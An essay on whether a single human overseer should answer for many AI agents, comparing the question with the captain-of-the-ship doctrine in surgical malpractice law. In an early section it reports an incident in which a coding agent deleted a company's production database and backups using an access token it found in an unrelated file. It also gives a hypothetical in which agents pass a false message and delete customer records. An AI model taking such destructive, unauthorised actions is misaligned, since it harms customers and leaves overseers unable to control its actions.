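# Holding one human supervisor responsible for many AI agents

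## Who answers when one person supervises many AI agents

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions itself, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. Companies have begun to run these agents in groups, each overseen by one employee. The overseer starts the agents, assigns their tasks and checks their work. The agents act at the same time, often faster than anyone can read, and pass work to one another. When one of them does damage, somebody has to explain it and somebody has to bear the loss. A common proposal is to hold the overseer responsible for everything the group does.

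Emma Wiles, a Boston University professor who studies how AI affects workers, advised companies to give every agent a human owner who answers for whatever the agent does wrong (interview in Dunham, 2026, *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*). Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group, who worked with Wiles on the same research, told Fortune (2026) in May that because nobody can hire, fire or review software, "some human person has to be responsible for that process". Kropp is surely right that a person must be responsible, but it does not follow that this person should be the overseer, or that one person is enough.

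The job of supervising many AI agents is still taking shape. Jared Spataro, a marketing executive at Microsoft, calls the person who does it an "agent boss", according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* projects that one manager with a small human team will direct hundreds of agents around the clock. Teams of dozens of agents already exist. Companies have been slower to settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. ITPro cites a 2025 survey by the software company Asana of 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain, in which a third did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI.

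### Ten agents and one bad night

Suppose one supervisor at an online subscription company oversees ten AI agents that answer customers, issue refunds and edit account records. At two in the morning, an agent that handles refunds sends a message to an agent that edits records, incorrectly stating that a batch of customers have closed their accounts, when they had only asked for a refund on one month. The second agent deletes their records. The supervisor, who went home at six, finds out the next day from angry customers, some of whom have lost credit they had paid for in advance.

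The company is invented, but a simpler version of the accident has happened. In April 2026 Jeremy Crane, the founder of the car rental platform PocketOS, gave an AI coding agent a routine task. Aquino (2026) recounts in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials, decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, and found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. The deletion erased PocketOS's production database and its backups, and Crane was still restoring service thirty hours later. Aquino first writes that Crane accidentally deleted the database, then corrects herself to say, more precisely, that his agent did.

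PocketOS had one agent and one person, who was also the head of the company. With ten agents, it is harder to explain what happened, because the agent that deleted the records was acting on another agent's mistake. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that a human overseer may communicate only with a team's lead agent, while the agents communicate among themselves unprompted. A mistake by one agent can then cause failures in the agents downstream.

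Other people are also involved besides the overseer. *Acting with AI* (2026) opens by asking who is acting in such a case: the human who gave the instruction, the developer who built what the agent is able to do, or the system that chose its own path. The company deployed the agents and takes the revenue. The developer built the AI system and perhaps left it too ready to trust messages from other agents. Somebody, probably a manager, decided that one overseer was enough for ten agents and that the agents could run unwatched at night. Deloitte lists the number of agents one human can manage and be accountable for among the things business leaders may need to consider. That seems right, since overseers do not normally choose how many agents they get.

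### Four meanings of "responsible"

Before asking who was responsible for the deleted records, it helps to notice that the word has at least four meanings here.

A person can be responsible for something before anything goes wrong, as a night guard is responsible for a building. This kind of responsibility is a duty, and what it requires depends on the job. The overseer may have a duty to write clear instructions, limit which agents can delete records, and read the activity log every morning. If the company never asked her to watch the agents at night, she had no duty to do so. The company has duties of its own, such as keeping backups.

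After the event, responsibility can mean answerability, which is being open to a legitimate demand to explain and justify what happened. Customers can make that demand of the company, and the company can make it of the overseer. She may have a good answer, such as that the false message looked just like hundreds of correct ones and she had tested the agents on similar messages the week before. But she needs records of what the agents did to give any answer. Alexander Feick of the security firm eSentire told ITPro that a company cannot defend the way it works if it cannot reconstruct the chain of events.

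Deserving blame normally requires fault. The overseer deserves some blame if she gave the records agent permission to delete accounts because she could not be bothered to set up an approval step. If she had warned her manager twice that she could not keep up with ten agents, and he had told her to cope, most people would blame him.

Finally, being responsible can mean having to pay. The company may have to compensate its customers even if nobody there did anything wrong, and its insurer may pay the bill though nobody thinks the insurer was at fault.

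The duty to oversee the agents, the obligation to explain what happened, blame, and financial liability can all fall on different people. In one quite plausible case, the overseer performed her duty, owes an explanation and gives a good one, and deserves no blame, while the company pays. An employee told on her first day that she is "responsible for" ten agents may reasonably take this as a description of her duties. She could discover after an accident that her employer also meant that she would have to explain what happened, take the blame and pay.

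### Fault, strict liability and paying for others

Courts in civil cases are mostly concerned with who pays. A contract often settles this between the company and its customers. Tort law, which deals with wrongs outside contract, matters more between parties who have no contract with each other, such as the customers and the overseer, or the customers and the developer.

The usual basis for a claim in tort is negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises a July 2026 legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that works out how English law applies to new technology. Under English law, he explains, a defendant is negligent if they owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused foreseeable harm. The overseer would be negligent if a reasonable person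 in her position would have required approval for mass deletions. The company could be negligent too. Gabison and Xian describe claims for negligent selection, where someone puts an unsuitable agent on a task, and for negligent supervision, where the level of care required rises with the danger. By that reasoning, agents that can delete accounts need closer watching than agents that answer questions about opening hours. Gabison and Xian add that a principal, the person who delegates the work, is not usually liable for allocating too many tasks. If courts took the same view of an overloaded overseer, customers would struggle to challenge the decision to give her ten agents.

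Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was at fault. It often applies to the makers of defective products, so it mainly affects the developer. Whether it applies to an AI agent depends on whether the agent counts as a product. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover pure software, as Whittaker notes, although the Law Commission plans to review the point. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI agents are in most respects like traditional products and that American tort law needs adjustment more than replacement. He focuses on the liability of developers and deployers.

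Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. The most familiar form is respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", under which an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. A claimant has to prove that the employee was negligent. H2O's *Vicarious Liability*, a chapter in an open law casebook, explains that the claimant need not prove that the employer was careless or that the employer's own conduct caused the harm.

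Courts decide who counts as an employee by looking for a right of control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats an agent as an employee if the principal directs how the agent works, or has the power to do so. ("Agent" in this branch of law means a person who acts for another, not an AI system.) H2O contrasts a shop clerk, who works the hours and follows the methods set by the shop owner, with an electrician who fixes the lights in his own way with his own tools. The owner is generally liable for the clerk's negligence but not for the electrician's. The clerk is still an employee when the owner is on holiday and directs nothing, because the power to direct the work is enough.

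The overseer has the right to instruct or stop any of her ten agents, but at two in the morning she had no actual control over them. A more basic problem with treating her as their master is that she is an employee herself. When a foreman's crew does careless work, under respondeat superior the company that employs them all is liable, rather than the foreman. A rule that made the overseer pay for every wrong her agents commit would give her the liability that the law ordinarily places on her employer.

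### Why employers pay, and why AI agents do not fit

In sixteenth-century English law, a master was liable only for acts he had commanded, and the rule widened as industry grew. *Captain of the Ship*, Blumenreich's 1993 article for nurse anaesthetists, reviews the justifications collected by the torts scholar William Prosser. The employer sets the work in motion and has control over it. It profits from the work and so should bear the resulting damage. It can spread the cost among its customers through prices or insurance, which an individual worker cannot do. An employer that expects to pay will also choose its staff more carefully and take more precautions. Prosser thought that neither control nor the employer's greater wealth could justify the rule by itself. He concluded that vicarious liability reflects society's judgement about who should carry the risks of doing business.

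All four reasons apply to the company with the ten agents. It chose the AI system, takes the subscription money, sets the prices and buys the insurance, and can hire a second overseer. The overseer has only a share of the control and some influence on precautions.

Vicarious liability does not readily apply here, however, because it needs a wrongdoer other than the person who pays. The records agent cannot be negligent in law, and no one can sue it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement rules out vicarious liability for the actions of an AI system because the system is not a legal person. Under the American Restatement, Kolt (2026) notes, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them. Kolt observes that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later,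 and that the Restatement cites a single article in support and none of the earlier scholarship against its position. Some writers would treat agency as a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying the doctrine to more autonomous systems. Gabison and Xian assume for their analysis that a principal can have enough control over an AI agent to be vicariously liable. Neither the taskforce's statement nor the Restatement binds a court, so the question remains open, but anyone suing over the deleted records today would be unwise to rely on the minority view that the doctrine can apply.

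Other parts of the doctrine also assume that the employee is a person. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an employer is not liable if the employee was acting for his own purposes, with no intention of serving the employer. It is not clear how a court would apply that test to the records agent. The law also cannot discipline the agent as it would a careless clerk, who may lose a job or be sued personally. Kolt doubts that fines or social disapproval could work on AI agents in any conventional way.

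Customers who want to hold the company vicariously liable must find a human employee who was at fault, and the overseer is the nearest one. Whittaker confirms that an employer can be vicariously liable where a human employee acted wrongfully while using AI. So even a claimant with no wish to harm the overseer may have to argue that she was negligent to get compensation from the company. The claimant can instead allege that the company itself was negligent, or rely on a non-delegable duty under English law, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Mishcon de Reya report the taskforce's view that an organisation that owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm done by an AI system even if it used the system with care. But these duties cover only some relationships, probably not including an online subscription.

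### Coherence, fairness and prevention

"Should the overseer be solely responsible?" runs together three questions that could have different answers.

One question is whether it is coherent to hold a supervisor solely responsible for what many agents do. If that means she pays for the harm, it plainly is, since employers have long paid for wrongs they did not commit. It is much less obvious that she can deserve all the blame for something she could neither see nor stop. The word "solely" is also a problem, because a person can be responsible for all of a harm without being the only one responsible. Gabison and Xian explain that when courts cannot separate several causes of one harm, they may make each party liable for the whole of it, so that the victim can sue any of them for the full amount.

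A rule that holds the overseer responsible may be coherent but still unfair. She earns a salary whether the agents do well or badly, cannot raise prices to cover a loss, and did not decide that there would be ten agents. On the other hand, she accepted the job, and the customers did nothing to cause the loss.

It is unclear whether sole responsibility would make such accidents less likely. It would give the overseer a strong reason to check carefully, but it would also give the company less reason to pay for a second overseer, because somebody else would bear the cost of a mistake. The research behind Wiles's advice offers some support for the first effect. Dunham reports that roughly 1,200 managers in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to review five documents with errors planted in them. Some were told that an AI tool had produced the documents, some that an "AI employee" called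 ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee had. For most managers, the choice between "tool" and "employee" made little difference. But among the roughly 23% whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts, the "AI employee" label cut the share of errors they caught by about 16% compared with the "tool" label. Wiles thinks these managers had stopped regarding the work as theirs. If so, a clear sense of ownership does make people check better. However, the experiment changed only a label, and nobody's liability depended on the result. A person can also review five documents in 20 minutes, but may not be able to keep up with ten agents working all night.

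The closest precedent is the captain-of-the-ship doctrine in surgery. From 1949, some American courts used it to hold surgeons liable for the negligence of everyone assisting them in the operating room, even when the surgeon had done nothing wrong and the hospital had hired and paid the assistants. The surgeon was nominally in charge of the whole team but too busy with the patient to watch it.

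## How surgeons became liable for everyone in the operating room, 1914 to 1949

A patient hurt by a careless nurse during an operation in early twentieth-century America could in principle sue the nurse, the hospital or the surgeon. Nurses often could not pay, and most hospitals were charities, which courts in many states refused to make pay damages to their patients. Surgeons earned fees and had no such protection. According to LSU Law's *Hospital Employees*, a legal guide for physicians, this is why courts began to treat the acts of hospital staff as those of the patient's doctor.

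That explanation accounts for a good deal but does not fit every case. In two of the cases that built up the surgeon's liability, doctors owned or practically owned the hospital. Courts also faced the problem, unrelated to money, that a patient under anaesthetic cannot tell who hurt him.

### Why the hospital did not pay

Leonard, in *Independent Duty Of A Hospital To Prevent Physicians' Malpractice*, traces charitable immunity to a British ruling of 1846 and to the theory that a charity could lawfully spend donors' money only on the purposes they gave it for. Some American courts, including Pennsylvania's, adopted this "trust fund" theory. Others held that a patient who accepts charity gives up the right to sue, and some thought that respondeat superior applied only to employers who made a profit. Still others feared that people would stop giving to hospitals if their gifts might be paid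 to injured patients.

Leonard rejects most of these arguments. He calls the waiver theory a "pure fiction", since a paying patient receives no charity and even a patient treated for free does not agree to careless treatment. He adds that it "was never quite clear" why profit should matter. The worry about donors is harder to dismiss, because an award large enough to close a small hospital would have harmed everyone who later needed care there. But the rule left one injured patient to bear a cost that the hospital's whole community could have shared, and most states had abandoned it by 1961.

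Hospitals had a second defence, which did not depend on their charitable status. The New York Court of Appeals gave the best-known statement of it in *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914). Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder, paying $7 a week for her board. The house physician found a lump, and a visiting surgeon advised an operation. By her account, which the court had to assume was true, she agreed only to an examination under ether and said there must be no operation. While she was unconscious, a surgeon removed a tumour. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers. She sued the hospital.

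Judge Benjamin Cardozo could not say that the patient had waived her rights by accepting charity, because she had forbidden what she was suing over. He relied instead on the relationship between a hospital and its doctors. He reasoned that a hospital finds doctors for its patients and the doctors act on their own responsibility, unlike clerks, who serve customers on a shop's behalf. He borrowed a Rhode Island judge's comparison with someone who, out of kindness, pays a physician to attend a sick neighbour. That person does not become the physician's master, and is not liable for malpractice if he chose the physician carefully. The New York Hospital could dismiss its doctors, but they would not have let it tell them how to treat a patient.

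This is persuasive for an eminent visiting surgeon who worked without pay, but less so for nurses. Cardozo applied it to them too, writing that nurses carry out doctors' orders, so a nurse preparing a patient for surgery acts as "the delegate of the surgeon to whose orders she is subject". The superintendent and the orderlies were still the hospital's servants, and if one of them injured a visitor, the visitor could sue the hospital, but Schloendorff could not.

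No surgeon was a defendant in the case, and Cardozo did not decide whether a surgeon must pay for a nurse's mistake. His reasoning, however, treated the nurse as working for the surgeon rather than the hospital. The surgeon's command of the operating room thus entered the law as a reason why the hospital should not pay.

### England before and after 1942

English judges had reasoned the same way a few years earlier. Linden's *Changing Patterns of Hospital Liability in Canada* quotes Lord Justice Farwell's opinion in *Hillyer v. St. Bartholomew's Hospital* (1909). Farwell wrote that once the door of the operating room closes, the nurses stop taking orders from the hospital. The surgeon is "for the time being supreme", he wrote, and no surgeon would agree to operate if the hospital's governors could interfere. Farwell, too, was explaining why a hospital was not liable. For the next three decades,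 lawyers understood English hospitals to be liable when their nurses were careless in routine tasks, but not when nurses or doctors were careless in professional ones.

The Court of Appeal rejected that distinction in *Gold v Essex County Council* in 1942, calling it "unworkable and contrary to plain sense". A radiographer employed at a hospital run by the council had injured a patient with a negligent ray treatment, and the court had to decide whether the council could be liable for skilled work that nobody could expect it to supervise. Lord Greene answered that the hospital itself owes the patient reasonable care in treatment and cannot delegate that duty, even to a surgeon working under contract. The hospital's liability therefore no longer depended much on whether it could direct the radiographer's work.

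Lord Justice Denning went further in *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951). Hospital authorities have "no ears to listen through the stethoscope", he wrote, so they must work through their staff and answer for them, as a railway does. In *Roe v Minister of Health*, a 1954 case in the England and Wales Court of Appeal, he extended this liability to everyone on the staff, whether full-time or visiting, including anaesthetists and surgeons. The only exception was a doctor whom the patient had chosen and employed.

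Linden attributes the change largely to money. He argues that judges had been reluctant to burden poor charities and became more willing once the Ministry of Health had taken over most hospitals. That may well explain how far Denning felt able to go in the 1950s, but it cannot explain the 1942 decision, which came before that takeover. Linden also notes that no reported English or Canadian decision had yet made a hospital pay for a nurse's negligence inside the operating room, so the new principle remained largely untested there.

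English law did not make the surgeon liable in the hospital's place, either. Lord Nathan, whose textbook Linden considers probably the best summary, concluded that a surgeon is not liable for a hospital nurse's mistakes merely because she is temporarily under his control. An English judge took a similar position in an 1866 case in which a nurse had scalded a patient in a hip bath, saying that the doctors would not be liable "unless near enough to be aware of it and to prevent it".

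### How a surgeon could borrow a nurse

American courts held surgeons liable for others in the operating room under the borrowed-servant rule, which treats an employee lent to someone else as that person's employee for some purposes. The rule is much older than modern surgery and applies to all kinds of work. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania set it out step by step in *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), the case that compared the surgeon to a ship's captain.

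Suppose a hospital employs a nurse and sends her to help at an operation. To decide whose servant she is, the court applies the usual test of employment, the right of control, to the act that caused the harm rather than to her job as a whole. She may be the hospital's servant when she makes beds and the surgeon's when she hands him gauze. She can also be the servant of both at once, if the work serves both and helping one does not mean abandoning the other. If the evidence about who controlled the act supports more than one answer, a jury decides.

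The Pennsylvania court gave an example from outside medicine, in which a city policeman caused an accident while driving a truck for an animal rescue charity. He was the charity's servant for that drive, even though he was still a policeman.

Whether the surgeon or the hospital was liable for a nurse depended largely on what courts counted as control. English courts, as Linden describes them, presumed that a loaned employee still worked for the regular employer, who had to prove otherwise. They asked who paid the worker, who could dismiss him, how long the loan lasted, what machinery he used and whether he was skilled. A nurse who helped at a one-hour operation would probably have remained the hospital's servant by most of those tests. American courts that looked mainly at who gave the orders in the operating room treated the nurse as the surgeon's servant. Linden finds it a mystery that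 courts so often held only one of the two employers liable when they could have held both.

The Supreme Court of Oklahoma applied the rule to surgeons in an early case, *Aderhold v. Bishop* (1923). Bertha Bishop had an operation in July 1917 to remove a goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland. A basin of hot water rested on the table between her ankles. The head nurse dipped gauze in it, wrung it out and passed it to the two surgeons, who used it to soak up blood. Bishop woke with badly burned feet and ankles. Everyone agreed that the operation had been a success, that the surgeons had done nothing wrong and that the nurses had been careless.

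The surgeons in *Aderhold v. Bishop* argued that they had promised only to operate, not to answer for the hospital's employees. The court held them liable for the nurses' negligence because the nurses worked under their direction during the operation and were therefore their servants. It also reasoned that an unconscious patient is at the mercy of the people around her, and a modern operation needs several of them, so patients would often have no remedy unless the surgeons in charge were liable. The appeal judges thought the jury's award of $12,620 was too high, and let Bishop keep her judgment only if she gave up everything above $7,500.

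Two features of the case limit what it proves. The surgeons practically owned the hospital, and as its officers they hired and dismissed the nurses. The court treated this as a separate role from their medical partnership, but they had more power over the head nurse than most surgeons would have had. The court also defined a borrower's liability narrowly, making him responsible for borrowed employees "so long as he exercises actual supervision over them". A surgeon too busy to supervise anyone might have escaped liability under that definition.

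### The lost sponge

The surgeon's own conduct was also in question in *Ales v. Ryan*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1936. In April 1929, Fred Ryan removed the gall bladder of Rose Carauddo, a 34-year-old widow with two children, at the Santa Clara County Hospital. Ryan was an unpaid member of the hospital's surgical staff and was standing in for the medical director, who had infected hands. Four months later, another surgeon opened Carauddo's abdomen and found a 14-inch-square gauze pad, which surgeons call a sponge. She died the next day.

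Two nurses had assisted Ryan, one who was in and out of the room and one who had never attended an operation before. Several witnesses remembered somebody announcing that the sponge count was correct, but neither nurse had counted the sponges, and nobody could say how many there had been. Ryan argued in defence that surgeons customarily relied on the nurses' count, because a surgeon absorbed in a difficult operation cannot also keep count.

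The California judges did not accept this as a complete defence. A surgeon who relies on a nurse's count must show that his reliance was reasonable, given her experience and the care he saw her take. Ryan should have noticed that nobody was counting. He could also have asked for sponges with metal rings or clamps attached, which two other hospitals in San Jose used, or postponed the operation, which was not an emergency. He "had the power and therefore the duty" to have the nurse count.

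All of this concerns Ryan's own carelessness. But near the end of the opinion, the court also wrote that a surgeon in absolute charge of an operation is responsible for an assistant's negligent failure to remove a sponge. It did not separate the two grounds for liability, although good supervision is a defence only to the first, which depends on what the surgeon himself should have noticed. Later courts could cite *Ales* for either ground, and the Pennsylvania judges in *McConnell* cited it for the second.

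### When the patient cannot say who hurt him

In October 1939, Joseph Ybarra went into a private hospital in California to have his appendix removed. Dr Tilley had diagnosed him, Dr Spangard was to operate, and Dr Swift owned the hospital and employed the anaesthetist, Dr Reser. Ybarra remembered Reser pulling him up the operating table and laying him back against two hard objects at the top of his shoulders. Then he lost consciousness. He woke the next morning with a sharp pain near his right shoulder, where he had never had trouble before. The pain spread down his arm, the muscles wasted, and he could no longer lift or rotate it. Two doctors who examined him thought that an injury, such as pressure or strain, had caused the paralysis.

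Ybarra sued the doctors, the nurses and Swift. The trial judge dismissed the case without hearing a defence, because Ybarra could not show which of them had hurt him or with what. The defendants argued that he was trying to hold them liable "en masse", even though some of them were not responsible for the others.

Ybarra relied on res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". This doctrine lets a court infer negligence from the accident alone if that kind of accident does not normally happen without negligence, something under the defendant's exclusive control caused it, and the injured person did not contribute to it. A healthy shoulder does not normally become paralysed during an appendix operation, and Ybarra could not have contributed to the injury while unconscious. Exclusive control was harder to show, because several people had handled him at different times and no single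 defendant had controlled everything that touched him.

Chief Justice Phil Gibson of the Supreme Court of California removed the obstacle in *Ybarra v. Spangard*, decided in December 1944. He reasoned that the doctrine exists to help an injured person when the other side holds the evidence. If a railway passenger who is awake during a collision can demand an explanation, he wrote, an unconscious patient surely deserves one at least as much. If patients had to name the person at fault, they could recover damages only when the doctors and nurses chose to tell them who it was. So every defendant who had any control over Ybarra's body, or over the instruments that might have hurt him, had to explain what they had done. The court thought that some might then be liable and others not.

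Gibson reached this result by relaxing the requirement of exclusive control. He noted that California courts already required only a right of control, not actual control. For example, a drinks bottler may be liable for a bottle that bursts in a shop long after it left the factory, if nobody has altered it. He also remarked that nurses and assisting doctors normally become the temporary servants of the surgeon in charge, who may be liable for their negligence. That remark later helped people suing surgeons. But the main ruling did not depend on it, because the court required every defendant to give an explanation, including those who had no authority over anyone else.

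*Ybarra* addressed a problem of proof. Swift, whose hospital was a private business, was one of the defendants, and nothing in the opinion suggests that the defendants could not pay. In *Aderhold*, nobody doubted how Bishop was burned or that the nurses had been careless, and the dispute was over who should pay. A rule that makes the surgeon pay for everyone's carelessness deals with both problems, because the patient no longer needs to identify the careless person or worry about whether that person has any money. But the proof problem by itself only justifies making the people who were present tell what they know.

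In practice, defendants who could not explain the injury had to pay for it. At the second trial, held without a jury, everyone who had attended Ybarra testified that they had seen nothing that could have injured him. The judge accepted that they might be honest but concluded that something had happened that they had not noticed. He gave judgment against every defendant, which was very harsh on a nurse who had done nothing wrong and seen nothing. In 1949 the California Court of Appeal upheld the result in *Ybarra v. Spangard*, observing, in words it credited to Justice Holmes, that "law does not always keep step with logic". Linden calls the decision a remarkable way to break a "conspiracy of silence" among doctors, but thinks it distorts res ipsa loquitur.

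In *Roe*, an English case of 1954, the defendants met the same demand for an explanation and won. Two men had minor operations on the same day in 1947, and both woke paralysed from the waist down. Denning held that the hospital and the anaesthetist had to explain what had happened, and could not both escape liability by blaming each other. They explained that the hospital had stored the glass containers of anaesthetic in carbolic acid to keep them free of germs, and that the acid had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Some other hospitals dyed the disinfectant a deep colour, which would probably have revealed the leak, but the anaesthetist had never heard of this precaution, and competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not generally know of the danger. The court found no negligence, so the two men received no compensation.

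### The caesarean in Philadelphia

In *McConnell v. Williams*, an obstetrician named Williams agreed to deliver Mrs Joseph McConnell's baby by caesarean and to care for it until the family doctor took over, for a fee of $200. He suggested the Jewish Hospital in Philadelphia, a charity where he was one of the chiefs of the obstetrical staff. On 3 December 1943, the day before the operation, he asked one of the hospital's interns, or trainee doctors, to assist him and look after the baby. That intern would not be on duty, so Williams asked for another by name.

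Mrs McConnell bled so heavily during the operation that she needed all of Williams's attention. When he had delivered the baby, a girl, he handed her to the intern, who was to tie the cord and put silver nitrate in her eyes. Pennsylvania required this or a similar treatment for every newborn, to prevent an infection that can cause blindness. Because silver nitrate is caustic, the proper method was to put one or two drops in each eye and rinse promptly. According to a nurse the family had hired, the intern filled a syringe and squirted the liquid once into the left eye and twice into the right. He did not rinse either eye while the nurse was in the room, which she said was another five or ten minutes. The girl lost her right eye and had severe, permanent scarring in the left.

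Her father sued Williams, arguing only that the intern had been careless and that Williams was liable for it. He did not accuse Williams himself of any negligent act or omission, and apparently accepted that Williams was a surgeon of high repute who had operated well. The trial judge ruled that Williams was not responsible as a matter of law and ended the case without sending it to the jury. Lawyers on both sides agreed that Pennsylvania had no exact precedent.

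Williams's own testimony damaged his case the most. He answered "Sure" when asked whether everyone in the operating room was subject to his orders during the operation, and he agreed that the intern was bound to obey him. He also said that putting in the drops took no special skill, and that midwives, students and people with no medical education did it. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania took this to mean that he didn't have to use an intern, but had chosen to borrow one to carry out part of what he had promised Mrs McConnell.

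The court wrote that until a surgeon leaves the operating room, he is in the same complete charge of those assisting him "as is the captain of a ship over all on board", a comparison that gave the later doctrine its name. It thought such control essential to protect an unconscious patient. A footnote cited cases on a captain's personal liability for the negligence of his officers and crew, including people he had not hired. The court also quoted a maxim from an earlier Pennsylvania case, "Responsibility is commensurate with authority". It said Williams would be responsible for what the intern did under his control "whether defendant actually exercised it or not".

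Despite this language, the court did not hold Williams liable. It held that the trial judge had been wrong to end the case, and that a jury should decide whether the intern was Williams's servant when he treated the baby's eyes. The jury could find that the intern was if it accepted Williams's evidence about his own authority, or it could find that the intern had been working only for the hospital. The court limited its reasoning to the operation, because nurses and interns who care for patients afterwards work for the hospital alone.

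### A right of control that Williams could not use

Linden describes *McConnell* as an extreme case in which a busy obstetrician "had no opportunity to supervise" and yet was liable. He overstates the result, since the case went back for a trial, but his objection to the reasoning is good. Williams had the right to tell the intern to use two drops and rinse, but he could not have watched the syringe while trying to stop his patient's bleeding, and it would have been wrong to try. He said "Sure" to a question about whose orders counted in the room, but nobody had asked him how many people he could supervise at once. A person overseeing ten AI agents could also truthfully say that their orders counted, even if they could not supervise all ten at once.

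Williams shared little with an ordinary employer except a right to give orders, which was of no use to him at the critical moment. The court could reply that vicarious liability has never depended on a chance to intervene, since a shop owner is liable for her clerk even while she is on holiday. But the shop owner chose the clerk, takes the profit and can spread the loss. Williams had a fee and the use of an intern for one operation, and the hospital employed the intern before and after it.

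Williams's promise is a better ground for liability. He had agreed to look after the baby as well as the mother, and had chosen the intern who would do it. If someone is paid to do a task and delegates it to a helper, he can fairly be held responsible for how the helper does it, even if he is busy elsewhere. Williams had also planned the arrangement a day ahead and could have told the intern then exactly what to do. This argument makes a surgeon liable only for what he personally agreed to do, whereas the ship comparison suggests he is liable for everyone in the room.

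The maxim also doesn't clearly support the result. If responsibility is proportional to authority, a surgeon who has formal authority but cannot use it for ten minutes should bear less responsibility during that time. The hospital, as the intern's regular employer, also had authority and should bear some of the responsibility. The court accepted that the intern could have been serving both the surgeon and the hospital. But the hospital was a charity in a state whose courts had long protected charities' funds, and the family had sued only the surgeon.

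The court never gives that immunity as a reason, but it does say that without the surgeon's liability the law "would fail in large measure to afford a means of redress", words taken almost directly from *Aderhold*. LSU Law and Linden are probably right that courts wrote such passages because hospitals were immune. The need for a remedy is a strong reason for somebody to compensate a child who has lost an eye, but it does not show that the surgeon should. In England, where the courts had begun to make hospitals pay, the same need supported holding the hospital liable.

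The Pennsylvania court borrowed from *Aderhold* but required only the right to supervise, without noting that the Oklahoma judges had required actual supervision. The difference would have mattered a great deal to Williams. Later judges could follow the court's order and ask a jury in each case who had controlled the careless assistant, or they could follow its description of the surgeon as captain, which applied to surgeons in general, and treat the question as already answered.

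## How the captain-of-the-ship rule spread and why courts dropped it, 1949 to 2001

After *McConnell*, courts applying Pennsylvania law extended the surgeon's liability to cover the acts of people further and further from the operating table. Within fifteen years, these included a medical student in the corridor and a technician from the blood bank.

### A surgeon who did not operate

In September 1956 a nail ricocheted from a nail gun and broke a bone in the leg of a construction worker named Yorston. He carried a note from his family doctor saying that he was allergic to penicillin and must never have it. At Episcopal Hospital in Philadelphia he showed the note to a nurse and to Rex, a fourth-year medical student working as a junior intern. Rex took his medical history but forgot to write down the allergy. By the time he remembered, Yorston was in the operating room, and Rex was not dressed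 to go in. He called the nurse anaesthetist to the door and asked her to add the allergy to the history, but nobody could later establish whether she did.

Hatemi, a surgical resident, took out the nail and ordered penicillin every four hours. Yorston said he protested so often that the nurses thought him a pest. He received three doses, and about a week later he had a stroke that changed his personality.

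Yorston sued the hospital but dropped the claim because the hospital was immune as a charity. The remaining defendant was Edgar Pennell, a staff surgeon who had looked at the X-rays, discussed the treatment and given Hatemi the permission he needed to operate. Pennell could not dismiss Hatemi or Rex, and the hospital paid both of them. It paid Pennell nothing, but he charged the insurer $180 for the operation and his daily visits.

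The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld a jury's verdict against Pennell in *Yorston v. Pennell* (1959). Justice McBride reasoned that Pennell had chosen Hatemi to operate in his place, so Hatemi was his agent. Hatemi had told Rex to take the patient's history, so Rex was Pennell's agent too. During the operation Hatemi commanded everyone in the room, so the law treated whatever Rex and the nurse anaesthetist knew as known to Hatemi, and therefore to Pennell, whom McBride described as "present in contemplation of law".

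McBride set one limit, which was that the work must also be the supervisor's own business or for his benefit. A right to supervise is not enough to make someone liable, he wrote, because otherwise an employee who supervised others would have to pay for their negligence. He thought Pennell met the condition, since Yorston was his patient and he collected the fee. An employee who oversees AI agents for a salary is much more like the supervising employee McBride described than like Pennell.

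Justice Benjamin Jones (1959), dissenting in *Yorston v. Pennell*, objected that Rex's mistake had nothing to do with the surgery, which had gone well. Suppose, he wrote, that a nurse tells the anaesthetist during an operation that certain rooms are unsafe because their last occupants had an infectious disease. Would the surgeon be liable if the anaesthetist later sent the patient to one of them? Jones thought the majority had turned the surgeon into a "convenient receptacle" for the negligence of hospital employees. His objection seems right. *McConnell* had justified the surgeon's liability on the ground that a patient is unconscious and helpless during an operation. Rex made his mistake before the operation. The penicillin harmed Yorston afterwards, and he was awake and complaining when the nurses gave it to him.

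### The injection in the next room

Two years later, the same court held a surgeon liable for an accident that happened before the patient reached him. In November 1955 Benjamin Rockwell was to have a minor operation on his right arm. He wanted a local anaesthetic, but his surgeon, Richard Kaplan, ordered a general one. At about 9:45 a.m., in a separate induction room, a resident working under Hrant Stone, the hospital's chief of anaesthesiology, injected sodium pentothal into Rockwell's left arm. The needle missed the vein and went into or beside an artery, which contracted and cut off the blood. Clots form about twenty minutes after blood stops moving, and Rockwell reached Kaplan after fifteen. Stone knew what had happened but did not tell Kaplan. Kaplan operated successfully on the right arm and learned of the accident around noon, but Rockwell lost his left arm.

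The jury found against both doctors (Jones, 1961, *Rockwell v. Stone*). Jones wrote the opinion upholding the verdict against Stone, whom he called the captain of the ship in the induction room. In Kaplan's appeal, *Rockwell v. Kaplan*, Justice Curtis Bok (1961) gave two grounds for holding Kaplan liable, each sufficient in his view. The first was Kaplan's own negligence, because the jury could find that he should have noticed the arm or asked about it. The second was that Stone had been working for Kaplan.

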